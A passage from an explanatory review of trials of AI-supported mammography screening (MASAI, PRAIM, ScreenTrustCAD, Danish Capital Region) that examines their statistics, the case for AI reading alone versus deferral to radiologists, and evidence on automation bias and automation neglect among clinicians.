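The gain also seems to have grown during the trial. Subtracting the early report's counts from the final ones leaves about 26,000 women. Among them, screening found roughly 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without. Chance could explain much of the increase. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it more, but Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could develop over time.

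One breast unit in Malmö read all the images with one version of one AI product, and the images all came from one make of X-ray machine. Fourteen of the unit's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Two of the radiologists had helped to design the trial, and readers knew which group each image belonged to, so their expectations could have influenced their decisions. A programme with less experienced readers or a higher recall rate might get different results.

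### Why the trial does not establish a 12% reduction in interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. The widely reported 12% reduction comes from dividing 1.55 by 1.76, which gives 0.88. Allegretto wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI-supported mammography reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%, and Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". Fewer women in the AI group did have an interval cancer, but AI may not have been the reason.

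The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading might therefore lead to 35% fewer interval cancers or 18% more. The groups differed by only 11 cancers. If both methods led to the same rate of interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70 fewer to 28 more.

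Non-inferiority is a more modest standard. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers than ordinary double reading, a margin that took into account the readings AI would save. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly passed. A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in this population, and the trial makes an increase that large unlikely.

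Lång and colleagues had also planned to test whether AI-supported reading was better than double reading on this measure, but the result does not show that it is. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the 12% reduction "nonsignificant", although the panel also thinks MASAI confirms a role for AI in the future of mammography.

If AI-supported reading prevents 12% of interval cancers, a trial like MASAI would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of showing it. EDITH, a much larger trial than MASAI, began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment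 has started.

Sensitivity improved in MASAI by more than chance would easily explain. Screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of the 355 in the control group. But sensitivity can rise without a fall in interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Since randomisation should give both groups similar numbers of cancers, most of the 65 additional ones in the AI group would probably have been diagnosed after the two years of follow-up, or never, had screening not found them.

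The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive ones, compared with 89 in the control group. The AI group also had fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 compared with 59). However, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the trial was not large enough to compare the characteristics of interval cancers.

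In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Lång calls the interval cancer rate a very good stand-in for breast cancer deaths. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis directly.

### PRAIM's radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI and closer to everyday practice. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, with 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five manufacturers. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

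Radiologists chose between the AI-supported viewer and their usual software for each examination, so the women were not randomly assigned to groups. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer to submit the report. In 59% of examinations in the AI group, one reader used the AI viewer and the other read without AI.

This freedom led to a bias the researchers had not expected. Some radiologists picked out all the examinations tagged "normal" in the worklist, read them in the AI viewer, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts together for much of the study, and because consensus meetings were easier when every reader had used the same software.

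If a radiologist did this with 100 examinations, 60 of them tagged normal, nearly all the cancers would be among the other 40, which would count towards the control group. The AI group would then appear to have hardly any cancers, even if the software worked perfectly. The researchers learned about the habit from radiologists during data collection and changed their analysis plan.

The researchers estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then weighted each examination by its probability of being in the opposite group. If two radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of every 100 examinations of a certain kind, each of those 90 would get a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten a weight of 0.9. Both groups would then have a total weight of 9, making the comparison fair for that pair and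 that kind of examination. Examinations read by radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI viewer hardly affect the result.

The adjustment made a big difference. The middle row of the table is a simple recalculation from the published counts. It gives both groups the same share of examinations tagged as normal but doesn't account for who read them.

| Comparison | Cancers per 1,000, AI / control | Recalls per 1,000, AI / control |
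|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 6.4 / 6.0 | 44.5 / 38.4 |
| Equal share of normal tags | 6.9 / 5.6 | 46.6 / 36.4 |
| Published adjustment for tags and readers | 6.7 / 5.7 | 37.4 / 38.3 |

The AI group's detection rate is higher in every row. The AI group also had more recalls in the raw counts, and adjusting for the tags widens the gap. The gap disappears only when the analysis also adjusts for the readers, probably because radiologists who recalled many women also tended to use the AI viewer more. That adjustment is sensible, but it means that PRAIM's finding on recalls depends on the statistical model much more than its finding on cancer detection does.

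Eisemann and colleagues found the same 17.6% gain in detection after adding the women's age, breast density and screening history to their model. They also ran a placebo analysis, which tests for an effect where there should be none, and found a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is reassuring, but the interval is too wide to exclude a bias of several percentage points. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

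PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed, or whether the additional detections prevented later ones.

### From 2,233 alerts to 204 cancers

The AI's effect is easiest to trace in PRAIM's safety net. The software rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, and 2,233 of them led to an alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, or 48%. Of those 1,077 examinations, 541 led to a recall, and 204 of the recalled women had cancer.

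The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, one for every 11 alerts. Among the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. The 204 cancers equal 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may overstate the benefit, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same images.

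Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. If very few did, the radiologists spared about a thousand healthy women a recall, but if many did, they dismissed correct warnings and a system that gave the AI more authority would have done better. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out through two to three years of follow-up, which would help show whether radiologists should keep the power to overrule confident AI findings.

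### Before and after in the Danish Capital Region

The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI-supported reading in November 2021, using the same product as MASAI. Unlike the earlier Danish simulation of decision referral, the live programme never lets the AI clear or recall a woman by itself. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) reports that one radiologist reads each low-scoring examination and two read each of the others with AI support.

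In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before AI shared the reading with 58,246 screened afterwards. Recall fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women. The number of healthy women recalled and the number of readings each fell by about a third. This looks like the most favourable result for AI from live screening when cancers and recalls are considered together.

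A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. The median time since the previous screen was 993 days for women screened with AI and 845 days for the earlier group. Tumours therefore had about five more months to grow, which would raise the detection rate even if the reading were identical. Vejborg, who heads the programme, compared women with similar gaps between screens. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, so the longer wait probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

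The fall in recalls is less convincing, because the recall rate was unusually high in the year before AI was introduced. The region's rate was 2.5% in the previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020. It rose to 3.09% in the year before AI, then fell to 2.46% with AI.

Partway through, in May 2022, the region also raised the score below which one radiologist was enough, and recall fell from 2.72% to 2.29%. A single reader tends to recall fewer healthy women than a pair does, so some of the reduction may come from removing a reader rather than from the AI's accuracy.

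A later analysis by Lauritzen covers 270,974 women and includes interval cancers. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%. The share of all known cancers that surfaced between screens, termed the "interval cancer ratio" in the abstract, fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. These are the same finding, because the ratio is 100% minus the sensitivity. The ratio can fall just because screening finds more cancers.

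Screening found 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women before AI and 7.8 with it. If the sensitivities apply to the same women, there were about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 in both periods. As in MASAI, the increase in cancers found at screening is much clearer than any reduction in interval cancers.

### What radiologists found in low-scoring images

At least one radiologist read every image in all three programmes, so the results show how many cancers radiologists found in images that nobody would have read under strict deferral.

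| Programme | Low-scoring examinations | Cancers radiologists found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, scores 1–7, early analysis | 30,464 | 6 | 5,100 |
| Danish Capital Region, low-risk group | 53,438 | 14 | 3,800 |
| PRAIM, tagged normal | 154,891 | 20 | 7,700 |

Finding these cancers took a lot of reading and caused many false alarms. In Denmark, radiologists recalled 215 women from the low-risk group to find the 14 cancers. Vejborg reports that each of the 14 was either new or had changed since the woman's last screen. The radiologists could compare the images with earlier ones, while the AI had only the current set. RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) describes a 62-year-old woman whose mammogram scored 2. A radiologist recalled her because the tissue had changed since her previous screen, and tests found an invasive tumour 25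 millimetres across.

Software that also examines earlier images might catch some of these cancers. The German system uses earlier images when they are available, and PRAIM's radiologists found fewer cancers among the exams it tagged as normal. But the programmes' thresholds and populations differ too much to tell whether earlier images are the reason.

The counts in the table may also be too low. Radiologists knew the AI had given these images a low score, which may have made them less likely to notice or pursue a subtle sign. The table also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

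The three studies support using AI to decide how much human attention each image receives, but they did not test strict deferral. MASAI offers some evidence about the images that a deferral system would pass on. Its radiologists read the highest-scoring examinations from a separate worklist in which about one woman in 14 had cancer, and false alarms across the whole AI group hardly increased. But these radiologists could see the AI's score and marks, which clinicians would not see under a system such as CoDoC.

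## The case for letting the AI decide alone

Some researchers believe that the best AI software is already as accurate as clinicians, or soon will be, even on the cases it would defer. If they are right, having a clinician review those cases makes patients wait, costs money and adds mistakes. CoDoC's results on tuberculosis support this view, since almost no cases were worth deferring to radiologists when it was paired with the two most accurate AI products. In breast screening, Fredrik Strand of Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm told the radiology news site AuntMinnie in 2023 that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". An announcement from Karolinska Institutet (2023) suggests that AI could eventually take over most assessments of screening mammograms.

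### Four ways of reading the same mammograms

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report the ScreenTrustCAD study in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI product, Insight MMG, independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it in a consensus meeting and decided whether to recall the woman.

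Because every examination had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found. For AI alone, they counted only the recalls and cancers among women the AI flagged.

| First readers | Flagged | Recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.38%) | 1,629 (2.93%) | 1,379 | 250 (4.50 per 1,000) |
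| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 (8.95%) | 1,556 (2.80%) | 1,295 | 261 (4.70 per 1,000) |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.69%) | 861 (1.55%) | 615 | 246 (4.43 per 1,000) |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 (10.80%) | 1,716 (3.09%) | 1,447 | 269 (4.84 per 1,000) |

AI alone found four fewer cancers than two radiologists, with just over half as many recalls. The data are compatible with a range from 7% fewer cancers to 4% more. Of the invasive cancers that were larger than two centimetres or had spread to the lymph nodes, AI alone found 78 and the two radiologists found 77.

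The AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but they also recalled 680 more healthy women, or about 45 for each extra cancer. When Dutch readers lowered their own threshold, the figure was about ten. Someone who favours AI alone could fairly call the radiologist's contribution over-referral.

Although the totals were similar, the AI and the radiologists found different cancers. The AI flagged 19 that both radiologists had passed as normal, and at least one radiologist flagged 23 that the AI had not. Those 23 women would have received a normal result if the AI had been the only first reader. Supporters of deferral want to use these differences to catch cancers that either would miss alone.

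### What the consensus meeting contributed

In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI worked alone only at the first reading. Two radiologists still decided every recall, and they dismissed 73% of the examinations the AI had flagged. Without them, the recall rate would have been 5.69%, nearly double that of ordinary double reading, and 2,916 women without a cancer diagnosis would have been recalled instead of 615. A table in the review by Sossavi and colleagues lists the study as having no consensus step, which could lead readers to attribute the whole reduction in recalls to the software.

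The consensus meeting also knew whether a radiologist had flagged an examination, which it would not know in a programme where AI was the only first reader. Subtracting rows of the table shows that the AI flagged 1,898 examinations that neither radiologist did. The meeting recalled 87 of these women, fewer than 5%, and 19 of the 87 had cancer. When a radiologist had also flagged the examination, the meeting recalled 774 of 1,264 women, or 61%.

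Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists in the meeting leaned towards dismissing the AI's flags because they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. They conclude that the study probably underestimates how many cancers the AI can find. But the same tendency would also have kept recalls down. If radiologists in the meeting had recalled cases flagged by the AI as often as cases flagged by radiologists, the recall rate for AI alone would have been about 2.3%. That is still lower than the 2.93% for two radiologists, but the reduction is less than half the one the study found.

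With a higher threshold, the AI could have raised fewer false alarms without a meeting, but it would have missed more cancers. The researchers tested only one threshold, which they had chosen for AI working alongside a radiologist. Since June 2023, the hospital has used AI with one radiologist rather than AI alone. Lunit, which makes the software, reimbursed the hospital's costs for the study and had paid Strand speaker fees.

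### Leaving the "normal" mammograms unread

ScreenTrustCAD kept humans for the suspicious cases. PRAIM's automation scenario instead removes human readers from the 56.7% of examinations that the AI tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues estimated that this would result in 16.7% higher detection, 15.0% lower recall and 19.4% fewer consensus meetings than in the control group.

The higher detection comes mainly from the safety-net alerts, because leaving images unread can only reduce detection. Automation reduces recalls and work. Among the examinations tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists recalled about 94 healthy women for every cancer they found, roughly twice as many as for each extra cancer found by adding a radiologist to the AI in ScreenTrustCAD. Only 82 of the 1,905 women recalled from these examinations had a biopsy.

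The 20 cancers that radiologists found in this group may understate how many cancers automation would miss, because the radiologists could see the "normal" tag. In the control group, the software tagged 107,164 examinations as normal without showing the tag to anyone, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them, or one in about 4,300 examinations, compared with one in 7,700 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the examinations tagged normal in the AI group.

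The tag may explain the gap, but so could chance or differences between readers. On the less favourable figure, automation would miss about 13 cancers per 100,000 women screened that two unaided radiologists would have found. The scenario overall would still perform much better than ordinary double reading, provided radiologists responded to the remaining images as they did in the study.

### When the AI settles the radiologist's doubts

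*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tests deferral in reverse, with the AI deciding the cases that a radiologist marks as uncertain. It uses mammograms from Iran to compare this arrangement with four others.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without AI | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's output | 59.0% | 82.4% |
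| Radiologist, with the AI settling uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Whichever verdict is more serious | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

Letting the AI decide the uncertain cases gave the highest specificity and much better sensitivity than the radiologists had without AI. The abstract reports the 91.1% specificity as the result of using the more serious verdict, but the detailed results and the discussion report it as the result of letting the AI decide uncertain cases.

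Part of the improvement depends on how the researchers scored uncertain answers. Under their alternative scoring, radiologists who saw the AI's output had a sensitivity of 70.5% and a specificity of 86.5%. Compared with those results, letting the AI settle the doubtful cases raised specificity by 4.6 percentage points and left sensitivity unchanged.

The readers were four junior radiologists with two to five years' experience of mammography, whereas those in ScreenTrustCAD had a median of 17 years. Each junior radiologist read 300 cases, 20% of which were cancers, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening. The researchers also left out cases that expert radiologists had rated "probably benign", a category that often causes doubt.

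Such a mix understates the burden of false alarms in screening. Half of the women flagged under the arrangement with the highest specificity had cancer. In the earlier population of 10,000 women with 60 cancers, the same sensitivity and specificity would detect about 42 cancers and produce 885 false alarms, so fewer than one in 20 flagged women would have cancer. AI alone would flag about 2,400 healthy women. Its threshold gave equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, which is poorly suited to a rare disease. The study suggests that AI can help inexperienced readers with cases they find difficult, but this software could not be used alone for screening at that threshold.

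### Why good advice did not make radiologists more accurate

An obvious alternative to using AI alone is to show radiologists its output and let them decide. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), having first reported results in 2023. The radiologists read past patients' chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

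The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. With the predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they took 4% longer over each patient. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

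To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the two opinions. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

*log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI*

A clinician who combined the information correctly would give both sources full weight (*b* = *d* = 1), counting only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The researchers estimated that clinicians gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 (*b*) and their own evidence a weight of 0.88 (*d*). An AI prediction that should by itself have multiplied their estimate of the odds of disease by ten therefore multiplied it by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

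Radiologists who give the AI too little weight waste good advice, but this should not make them less accurate, because they still adjust their judgment in the right direction. The harm came instead from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as though it came from a separate test, although they and the AI had used the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%. The AI processes the same image and gives 30%. The AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account, so it should probably make the radiologist less suspicious. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence becomes more suspicious instead, because 30% is higher than the 10% base rate. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, when they should have lowered them.

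Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, using clouding of the lungs as their main example. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss was very expensive, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Dividing the cases in the most accurate way led to fewer costly errors than having radiologists work alone, and saved about $4.90 per patient.

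This result supports letting the AI decide many cases alone, with strict deferral for the rest, because radiologists were more accurate than the AI where it was uncertain. The finding is specific to an algorithm published in 2019, and a better one might leave fewer cases for humans. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read deferred cases the same way they read the mixed set in the experiment.

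Later work confirms the automation neglect but suggests it may fade. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares its experiment with data from Agarwal and colleagues and finds that people gave AI advice too little weight in both. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have just stopped checking it as closely. The rates of agreement are consistent with either explanation.

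### Human–AI teams in other kinds of work

The pattern extends beyond radiology. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone.

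When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People were right about 55% of the reviews, and the combination 69%. On the birds, people reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

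If screening software becomes more accurate than most radiologists, these results imply that giving a radiologist the final say would usually reduce accuracy. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's suggestion and then made the decision. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance, as deferral does. Their average result was a gain of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way helps or hurts.

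The team has since built a version that updates itself, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, so it leaves out the kind of software that scores mammograms. People and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. They did better when they handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

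People might also do better if they found out when the AI had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and reports that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn from their results. AI explanations were associated with better combined performance when participants also received feedback, and with worse performance when they did not. Feedback in screening is slow because a missed cancer may take years to appear.

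Other ways of combining opinions may avoid the problem. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written patient cases. Groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because they made different errors that tended to cancel out. The result favours pooling human and AI opinions over leaving the decision to AI, although diagnosing written cases is very different from reading thousands of mostly normal mammograms.

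### Mistakes that repeat across a programme

A radiologist who tends to miss one kind of tumour affects only the women whose images they read, and a second reader may notice what they missed. Software with the same weakness would miss that kind of tumour in every woman in the programme. If the tumour is rare, these misses can have little effect on overall accuracy. ScreenTrustCAD found no significant differences by age, breast density or type of cancer, but it included only 15 cancers of the basal type, which is often aggressive.

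Supporters of AI can reply that a systematic error is easier to correct than scattered human ones because one update fixes it everywhere, but someone has to find the error first. A programme could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the images that the AI clears. But at the rate in PRAIM's control group, 10,000 of those images would contain only two or three cancers that radiologists would find, so a doubling of the AI's misses could go unnoticed for a long time. Matching cleared women against a cancer registry would be a better check, though it would take years.

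Performance can also change while the software stays the same. Google's system, for example, needed a new threshold in English screening centres. Dembrower and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was no standard procedure for detecting and correcting such changes.

Manufacturers have not validated their software for every kind of image. ScreenTrustCAD excluded 2,763 women with breast implants, almost 5% of those eligible, because nobody had validated the software for them. All the study's images came from one make of X-ray machine. Software that reads only the current images also can't take account of a lump that a woman mentions to the radiographer. Dembrower and colleagues say that AI would have to take account of symptoms, medical history and earlier mammograms before a programme could consider letting it read alone.

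A programme could answer much of this objection with fixed rules that send women with implants, new symptoms or unusable images straight to a radiologist. The AI would then decide alone only for women like those in its validation studies. This is still deferral, but it relies on facts that staff know in advance rather than on the AI's ability to identify cases it may misjudge.

The lack of long-term results is a harder objection to answer. ScreenTrustCAD cannot compare interval cancers between AI alone and two radiologists, because every woman had all three readings and the consensus meeting acted on a flag from any of them. Follow-up from MASAI and PRAIM can't provide that comparison either, because radiologists read every examination in both studies. Supporters can point out that double reading also misses many cancers, and that waiting for perfect evidence prolongs needless recalls. Those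 are good reasons to run a trial of AI reading alone, but they are not evidence of what it would find.

### What regulators and programmes allow

AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions usually support a clinician rather than act alone, according to Agarwal and colleagues, who cite a 2020 review. Autonomous software is already used in diabetic eye screening, so there is no general ban on machines giving results.

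Product approval may not be enough to let an AI read alone, because a screening programme can have its own rules about who must read each image. Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram independently, so a clinic there could not routinely use PRAIM's automation scenario. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define where AI-supported reading may replace human double reading, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal implications. Dembrower and colleagues write that reading by AI alone raises questions about responsibility for missed cancers, public acceptance, and how new radiologists would learn.

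Those who favour AI alone can reply that a rule requiring two readers reflects the evidence available when it was written and does not prove that two readers are safer. The rule also limits the evidence that routine screening can produce, because radiologists keep reading the images that AI would otherwise read alone. Trials of strict deferral, such as AITIC, can test what happens when radiologists stop reading those images.

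## Clinicians who follow wrong AI advice

Rules that leave the final decision to a clinician protect patients only if clinicians notice when the AI is wrong. Sceptics of human oversight doubt that clinicians notice often enough. In several experiments, clinicians often followed wrong advice. Those with more experience followed it less often but still sometimes did.

This is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists, on average, gave an AI's predictions too little weight. A radiologist can ignore much of an AI's good advice and still follow some of its bad advice, especially if the two look alike.

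### Overlooked problems and false alarms

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Clinicians make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, and a commission error when they act on a flag that is wrong. In breast screening, omission errors are missed cancers and commission errors are needless recalls.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system, and one medicine on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts for three patients. For another three it flagged the dangerous medicine, and for the last three it missed it and flagged a safe one. The students knew the alerts were occasionally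 wrong, and they could look up any medicine in a reference guide.

| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students also worked without alerts, which provides a baseline for measuring both the benefit of correct alerts and the harm of wrong ones. Correct alerts cut the share of dangerous medicines that students missed by 41 percentage points, and wrong alerts raised it by 29. At those rates, the alerts would prevent more omission errors than they caused if they were right for more than about 41% of patients.

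Anchoring is a related bias, in which people give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive, whether or not it comes from a machine. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, illustrate the difference between anchoring and automation bias with two imaginary radiologists, each reading the mammogram of a woman who has cancer. The first shows anchoring by worrying about faint spikes at the edge of a lump, then dropping the concern because the AI has given it a low cancer score. The second shows automation bias by signing off the mammogram without a close look because the AI has marked nothing, and so never sees the warning sign.

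Complacency is a failure to check a system that has usually been reliable. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are most prone to it when they are handling several tasks at once near the end of a shift.

Following the AI can also be reasonable, even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 images, and the AI is right about 70 of them. If the radiologist can't tell which 70, the best policy is to follow the AI every time and make 30 errors instead of 70. An experiment that looked only at the 30 images the AI got wrong would make this radiologist seem badly biased.

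### Wrong suggestions to novices and experts

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

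The table combines the study's results with details about the radiologists, which come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience of mammography | Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

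Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But as Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, nobody in the study rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the 37-point gap for the experienced group combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. In the prescribing experiment, the equivalent gap was 70 points, and only 29 of them were harm compared with having no alerts.

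A wrong BI-RADS category does not always change what happens to the woman. Categories 1 and 2, for example, both mean that she needs no further tests.

The radiologists' ratings of the AI and of themselves help to explain the results. The least experienced group gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, so deferring to it would have seemed reasonable to them. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean more false alarms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* later tested 20 trainees in breast imaging, using written cases rather than images, and likewise found that the senior trainees were much less easily swayed.

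Only five of Dratsch's radiologists had the kind of experience typical of screening readers, so their results are the most relevant to a screening programme but also the least certain.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include an unaided baseline. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions.

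The researchers chose mammograms on which the AI did badly. It left 14 of the 40 cancers unmarked and put false marks on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. Readers found a median of 71% of the unmarked cancers without AI, but 39% with it.

On the 14 normal mammograms with false AI marks, however, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, with three AI marks. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading without AI, but only two did after seeing the marks. The readers made more omission errors but not more commission errors. This fits the view in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that automation bias is strongest when the system indicates that a case is normal.

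Another possible explanation is that readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Everyone read without AI first, so the design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of seeing the same mammograms again.

The eye-tracking data suggest that the readers searched less with AI. On the unmarked cancers, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain why they found little more than half as many of these cancers with AI. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and still judged it harmless. Lyell and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people checked all the necessary information and followed wrong advice anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

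Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues found changes in visual search only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling because a reader can't tell from the absence of marks whether a mammogram is normal or the AI missed a cancer. The test included only six unmarked normal mammograms, which may have been too few to reveal a similar change.

A narrower search can also help. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the tumour instead of 4.4. Their overall accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation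 of cancers from normal mammograms. In both studies, the AI seems to have directed attention, which helps when it marks the right place and harms when it leaves the tumour unmarked.

### Time pressure and the pull of a number

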